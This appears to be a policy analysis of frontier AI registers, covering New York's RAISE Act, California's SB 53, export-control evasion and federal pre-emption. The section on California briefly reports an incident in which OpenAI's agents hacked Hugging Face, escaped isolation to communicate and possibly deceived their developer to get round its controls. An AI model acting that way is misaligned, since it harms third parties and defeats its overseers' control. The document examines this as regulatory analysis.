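Customer identification would help a developer link the 1,000 accounts and close them together if they shared payment cards, addresses or patterns of questions. A register could require developers to look for such links and warn each other, so that a company banned by one could not easily move to another. A determined company could still buy better false identities, but they would cost more.

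Having a general version and a separate version for vetted customers gives more protection against distillation. A company that distils the general version can collect only the answers that version gives. If the safeguards block detailed help with cyberattacks, the copied model has fewer examples of such help to learn from, although it may still gain general programming skill that makes it better at hacking. The most sensitive answers come from the vetted version, and the developer has only a few hundred customers of that version to monitor.

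If the American accusation against Moonshot is correct, a Chinese company could distill a restricted American model into its own and then publish the weights, giving people in every excluded country some of the restricted model's ability. Conditions on the American developer could not undo this. At most, they could slow the copying and make the copied model less capable.

### False identities and resellers

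According to Gibson Dunn, BIS found that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy chips that export controls barred them from buying directly. Access to a model is easier to pass on than a chip, since a front company in a permitted country only has to share a login.

The Diffusion rule partly answered this by looking at the ultimate parent company. A regulator could also check who owns and funds each vetted customer. The rule also suggested checking a data centre's location by measuring how quickly its computers respond to secure servers nearby. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a computer that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. This can confirm that a chip is still in the permitted country, but it cannot identify someone using the chip remotely from another country.

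Resellers are a bigger problem because many of them are legitimate. Businesses can reach Fable through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, and thousands of smaller companies build products on frontier models. The developer may know these companies but none of their customers. The 2024 cloud proposal would have required foreign resellers to check identities too, and a model register could require the same. Resellers of the general version might only need to confirm each customer's country and keep records. The simplest condition for the vetted version would be a ban on resale.

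Some people will still get past identity checks. The checks may only delay a well-funded intelligence service, which can create a convincing company or recruit an employee at a real one. They should be more effective against ordinary criminals, who would need to maintain a plausible business for months to use the vetted version and could lose access the first time the developer noticed an attack.

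### Customers who turn to foreign models

A country that cannot get an American model may use a Chinese one. This is a strong argument against restricting most of the world, and the Trump administration made a version of it when it withdrew the Diffusion rule. A bank in Poland that lost access to an American model would keep using AI, perhaps by downloading a Chinese model such as Kimi. The American developer would lose a customer and any chance of noticing misuse.

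The loss is smaller in China, where the filing system and American companies' own rules already keep the public from using most American models. An American ban on access from China would mostly affect people who already get around those rules.

The benefit of restricting a model depends on how far behind the alternatives are. If the best open-weight model can do everything the restricted model can, the restriction has drawbacks and almost no benefit. If the open-weight model is several months behind, the restriction gives banks, hospitals and software companies those months to find and repair their weaknesses before attackers have similar tools. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a non-profit, told Thomas and colleagues that it was still unclear how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models with fewer safeguards in the American market. A register could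 apply the same conditions to any company selling in the United States, but not to a file that Americans download from abroad.

A regulator could reduce the loss of customers by excluding as few countries as possible from the general version and applying the strict conditions only to the vetted one. The Polish bank could then use the general version for everyday work and apply for the vetted version to test its security. The regulator should also set an expiry date on each restriction, perhaps six months after registration, and renew it only if the model can still do something dangerous that foreign and open-weight models cannot.

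## New York's register and California's law without one

From 1 January 2027, New York will require the largest AI developers to register with the state. California's SB 53 regulates the same kind of company but has no register. Both laws make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and they share a revenue threshold (Davis Polk, 2026), so comparing them is a fair way to find out what a register adds.

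New York adopted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, then replaced its main provisions before they took effect. The new text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), bars a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file.

### Who has to register

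New York defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, whereas the federal proposal of 2024 left open whether to count them. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The duty to register can start long before release. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins a training run it intends to take past the threshold, and the ban covers developing and operating a model as well as offering it to customers. A company that keeps its only frontier model for its own staff may therefore have to register. Neither China's rules nor the 2024 design by McKernon and colleagues would require this.

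The Act applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. A model trained in Texas and used only by researchers in San Francisco seems to fall outside it, though the model might be covered if a colleague used it from a Manhattan office. This limit rarely affects registration, because a large developer that sells any frontier model in New York has to register anyway. It matters more for the reports that developers must send about their internal models.

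The revenue test leaves out well-funded laboratories with few sales. Safe Superintelligence, for instance, would not have to register unless its revenue passed $500 million. A company that only fine-tunes someone else's frontier model also seems to be exempt, because a frontier developer must itself use, or intend to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. The Act does not cover academic research at New York's accredited universities either.

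### What the register records

The registration duty is in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, which the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) gives in full. A disclosure statement must identify:

- the developer and every name under which it does business
- its main address and each office it has in New York
- its owners
- three people whom officials can contact

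A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the past five years. A publicly traded company must name only owners of 50% or more, so the register will lose most of its information about a company's investors when the company goes public. American securities law partly makes up for this by requiring most investors with more than 5% of a listed company to disclose their stake.

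The developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or a frontier model gets a new owner. The state will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details.

None of the required items describes a model. Suppose a private company in Seattle, with $700 million in revenue and a sales office in Manhattan, registers in January 2027. Its statement gives both addresses, names a fund that owns 6% of the company and lists three managers. That summer the company trains a model that is far better at hacking than anything it has sold. Its addresses, owners and managers have not changed, so section 1428 does not require a new statement until January 2029. In China, the company would need to file the model before offering it to the public.

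Registrants will also pay the cost of administering the Act, which the state will divide among them in "pro rata shares", although the section does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the cost were $6 million a year and six developers split it equally, each would pay $1 million. If one of the six failed to register, the others would each pay $1.2 million, which would give them a good reason to report the unregistered developer.

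### What the state can add without a new law

A small office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will run the register. Section 1428(2) requires a statement to contain "all the information required by the office". The office could therefore try to require developers to name their models. A developer might object that the next subdivision lists what a statement must contain, and that the legislature meant that list to be complete.

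Section 1429 gives the office a stronger legal basis. The office can adopt rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency, such as information about what happened after an incident. A rule requiring developers to report the name, training compute and release status of each frontier model would fit that description well. Without new legislation, the office could build much of the register that McKernon and colleagues designed.

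California's officials have less freedom. Early drafts of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change its definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but in the final version the Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature change them.

New York's office would find it much harder to impose conditions on who may use a model or where. Neither section mentions such restrictions, and few judges would accept a ban on customers in a particular country as a reporting requirement. The Act also gives the office no express power to refuse or revoke a complete statement, though it could still reject an incomplete one. Chinese officials turned filing into licensing by withholding acceptance, but a New York developer meets its duty by filing the statement and paying its share, and the law does not require it to wait for an answer.

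### Conditions that developers write themselves

The rest of the Act gives the state and the public more information than the register does:

| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year | Everyone, with some redactions |
| Transparency report on a model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | At or before release | Everyone, with some redactions |
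| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another agreed schedule | The office and agencies it chooses |
| Incident report | All frontier developers | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger | The office and agencies it chooses |

The internal-use summaries come closest to addressing the problem of powerful unreleased models. They must cover any assessment of catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. But the Act does not require a summary to name every model the company uses internally, so an official who receives a summary about two models cannot tell whether there is a third.

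A transparency report must include the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on its use, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The developer chooses those restrictions, but some can become legally binding, because a large developer must comply with its own safety framework. If a company promised in its framework to offer a model with strong hacking skills only to vetted security firms, and then sold access to the public, the attorney general could sue.

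This condition is weak. The company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It could also leave the promise out from the start, and a company that promises little has less to fear from this part of the law. The Act still makes it harder for a developer to drop a safeguard quietly.

### The price of not registering

After notice and a hearing, the office can fine a developer $1,000 for each day that it fails to file a statement or to correct false information. It can also collect the developer's unpaid share of the costs, so skipping the fee saves nothing. Over a year, the daily fine comes to:

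$1,000 × 365 = $365,000

$365,000 ÷ $500,000,000 = 0.07%

The smallest company that has to register earns this much in about six and a half hours. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, it is about 0.002% of annual revenue, while the European AI Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of theirs.

The attorney general can seek much larger penalties for some violations, up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) presents these as the fines that enforce the registration deadline, but adds that a state spokesperson declined to give specifics about action against companies that fail to register.

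The larger penalties might also apply to a large developer that doesn't file its statement. They cover a developer that "fails to publish or transmit a compliant document" that the Act requires, and in ordinary English, a company that files a statement through a website has transmitted a document. Section 1428's daily fine is also in addition to any other penalty under the Act. On the other hand, the section uses "filed", while the Act uses "transmit" for internal-use summaries, and the legislature wrote a separate, smaller penalty for not filing. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) treats the two separately, with the office punishing disclosure failures and the attorney general pursuing missing reports and false statements.

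The words about additional penalties make the broader reading slightly more likely, but a court would have to decide. If the attorney general won $1 million on top of a year of daily fines, the total would be $1.365 million, or 0.27% of revenue for the smallest company. Counting each day as a separate violation would raise the total to over $1 billion, but a judge would probably resist that because the Act sets the daily fine at $1,000.

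An order to stop operating would worry a large company more than any of these amounts except the last. The RAISE Act does not mention such orders, but it leaves remedies under other laws in place. For example, section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law lets the attorney general ask a court to stop a business from persistently breaking the law. Section 1428 makes it unlawful to operate without a statement, so the attorney general could bring such a case against an unregistered developer. This is probably the strongest enforcement tool the register gives the state, though nobody has tried it against an AI company that failed to file.

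### A new office with one full-time employee

The office is called DIGIT, for Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. It opened the registration portal on 10 November 2026, 52 days before the deadline. According to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, the office's first full-time employee was its deputy director, Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. Governor Kathy Hochul announced his appointment on 21 September.

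One lawyer with a website could probably run the register the statute describes, since only a handful of companies are likely to qualify. But reviewing safety frameworks and quarterly risk summaries takes people who understand how the models work. Hochul has also set up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, to evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review the frameworks. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) reports that its researchers will look at whether someone can manipulate a system or get dangerous results from it. The RAISE Act does not require developers to give the centre access to unreleased models, however, so it may be limited to studying publicly available ones.

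Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November. Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in the office, will lead it, and hiring was under way. The unit will also handle privacy, online scams, chatbots that talk to suicidal users, and intimate images, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), so it will have to divide its time between these and frontier models. James's office had already publicised a portal for whistleblowers at technology companies. The register does not list models, so the state may be most likely to learn from an employee's tip that a company has left one out of its reports.

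New York has at least solved the problem of funding its regulator, which bills the companies it supervises. StateScoop cites a survey of state technology officials in which 56% had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called staff shortages a major challenge. Most of those officials manage their own government's use of AI rather than regulate developers, but a regulator funded by companies still has an advantage over one that depends on the state budget.

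### California's year of disclosure

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It is a narrower successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Large developers must publish a safety framework and send summaries of their internal-use risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents to that office, normally within 15 days. The law exempts the incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests. It also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general enforces it.

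Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, presented SB 53 as a way to generate evidence through transparency. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies kept their commitments and would have to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

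A register like New York's would not answer that objection, because a company can list its address correctly and still ignore its safety framework. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027, answers it better. Its requirements are similar to California's, but it adds independent audits. An auditor with access to the company can compare what it promised with what its engineers did.

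SB 53 failed its first big test, the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The state concluded that the incident did not meet the threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI had told the European Union about the same hack under the AI Act.

New York's RAISE Act might not have covered the incident either. Under the act, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if somebody dies or is injured. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, but a break-in at one company is unlikely to cause $1 billion in damage. The incident could also have qualified if the agents deceived OpenAI to get around its controls. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) describes how they found an unintended way to communicate when they were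 supposed to be isolated. But the deception must also materially increase catastrophic risk and occur outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with safeguards switched off, so its lawyers would have had ample room to argue that the incident didn't qualify. New York's 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's, but neither deadline starts until an incident qualifies.

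### What California wants to change

In August, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) reported that OpenAI had asked for SB 53 to be amended to expand its safeguards. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

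Two major assessments of the state laws followed that autumn. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of California, New York and Illinois, argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. This is a fair argument against writing a particular safety test into law, but a much weaker one against a register of companies, because details such as addresses don't go out of date when training methods change. It applies more strongly to the 10^26 threshold, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation.

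*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a response to what it calls an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may get stuck with bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose evidence that officials can check. The report still recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government learns enough about serious incidents, and prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates the research behind its own successors.

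One of its 13 writers was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-wrote the 2023 registry proposal and has since joined Anthropic. Gillian Hadfield, another author of that proposal, advised the state on recommendations that it published eight days later. As the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out, California should:

- set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to companies
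- require independent testing during training, development and deployment
- widen incident reporting
- be able to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency
- be able to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement

These main recommendations do not include a register of developers or models, although California is creating a register of AI auditors under a recent law, AB 1405.

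Several of the recommendations would work better with a register of models. Suppose California learns on a Saturday night that a model is attacking hospitals and orders the developer to shut it down. Officials need to know who at the company can do it, which version is responsible and where else that version is running. New York's three contacts would answer the first question. To answer the other two, officials would need an entry for each model, with an up-to-date list of the cloud companies that host it.

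Independent testing during training raises a similar problem, because an auditor cannot examine a training run that nobody has disclosed. If developers filed a short notice at the start of each large run, the state would know when to send an auditor. Ziosi and colleagues also say that California has to decide early which companies to cover. A compulsory filing would make companies declare that they qualify, and a false declaration is easier to punish than a failure to come forward.

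The case for a register becomes stronger once California wants to give orders about particular models. The state had less need for one when it mainly wanted to collect published documents, because anyone can see whether a well-known company has posted a safety framework.

A proposed ballot measure would go much further than Newsom's advisers did. The California Legislative Analyst's Office describes a commission that would certify AI companies annually and could modify or revoke their certifications. Companies would pay registration fees and give notice before expanding a model's capabilities, and the commission could sometimes delay the expansion. This would effectively be licensing. It would let California withdraw permission, a power that New York's register lacks, but the commission would need many more experts than a register does.

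### Developers with nothing in the United States

Publishing model weights probably counts as deploying a model under the RAISE Act, which defines deploying as making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. But if people in New York downloaded weights from a foreign laboratory with no office, employees or bank account in the United States, the state would struggle to punish the laboratory, which could ignore a fine. The European AI Act requires a representative in the EU, but the RAISE Act does not require one in the United States, and the three contacts can live anywhere.

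Many foreign developers would not have to register anyway. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 with about a thirtieth of the computation in New York's threshold, and some Chinese laboratories may not have $500 million in revenue. Others have more reason to comply. Alibaba's shares trade in New York, so it could not easily ignore a court case there. A company that sells access to businesses in the state also wants to keep those customers, who can check whether it is on the public list.

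The Act does not clearly forbid those customers from using an unregistered developer's model. Its ban covers only large frontier developers, but its paragraph on daily fines applies to "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines. A hospital that runs downloaded weights on its own machines operates the model in the everyday sense. But it could hardly file a statement about its revenue and owners as if it had trained the model, so a court would probably limit the fine to developers. If the legislature wants customers to help enforce the register, as the 2023 proposal intended, it should state that duty plainly and give them a way to look up each model.

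### Sharing reports between states

A dangerous model can cause harm outside the state that received the report about it. DIGIT can pass incident reports and internal-use summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to New York's attorney general. Narayan proposes that DIGIT use a platform that financial regulators already share, which would give other states a secure channel without a new law. This is sensible because New York happened to put DIGIT inside a financial regulator.

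If a developer learned of an incident on 1 March, New York would have the report by 4 March, while California might wait until 16 March. DIGIT could tell California about the incident 12 days sooner, and could also alert states that have no frontier AI law and would otherwise not be told.

Companies may worry about leaks, and the Act only partly protects them. It exempts the shared reports from New York's public records law, but New York cannot change other states' records laws. DIGIT could reduce the risk by sharing reports only with states that promise confidentiality and can legally keep that promise. It could send the other states a short warning without trade secrets.

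States would also need to know when two reports concern the same model. A company might use a model's code name in a March report to New York and its product name in a June report to California. Giving each model an identifier would solve this with little effort, and DIGIT could probably create the identifiers under section 1429.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits a government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that X Corp., the owner of the social network X, was likely to win part of its challenge to a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought this forced the companies to express views on controversial subjects.

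An AI developer could make a similar argument about safety frameworks, in which it must explain how it judges catastrophic risks. New York could answer that the developer chooses its own thresholds and may remove trade secrets from the published version. The ruling does not bind federal courts in New York, although they might find it persuasive.

The register itself is legally much safer. Since 1985, the Supreme Court has allowed states to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, and companies already give states their names and addresses when they incorporate. A model's training compute is also a fact, though a developer might claim that the figure is a trade secret. Requiring the developer's opinion of how dangerous the model is would be riskier.

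If a court struck down the framework requirement, the Act's severability clause would keep the other provisions in force. New York would still have its list of companies, but much less information about them.

### Federal pre-emption

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created a task force to challenge conflicting state laws in court. A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws" would damage American innovation. Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility".

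A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone, so StateScoop overstates the order's legal effect when it says the order bans states from enforcing their AI laws. The task force would have to persuade a judge that a state's law conflicts with the Constitution or with existing federal law, and Congress has not passed a general law on frontier AI. New York opened its portal 11 months after the order.

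Congress is the more serious threat to New York's register. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, would pre-empt state AI laws, and in June 2026 a coalition of state lawmakers urged Congress to reject it. A law of this kind could end the register even if it worked well.

The patchwork argument has some force, because a developer will soon face three state laws with different deadlines, and the Illinois law also requires an audit. The states can reply that their laws overlap heavily and that a company can prepare one report to the strictest standard. If federal incident reporting requirements are at least as strict as New York's, DIGIT can also let developers follow those instead and send the state a copy.

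It made no such provision for registration. If Congress created a federal register of developers without pre-empting state laws, companies would have to file in both places. Filing twice would take little effort, but the fees could become a burden. If all 50 states opened a register and each charged a company $1 million a year, the smallest company above the revenue threshold would pay a tenth of its revenue. States could avoid this by running one register together and splitting a single fee.
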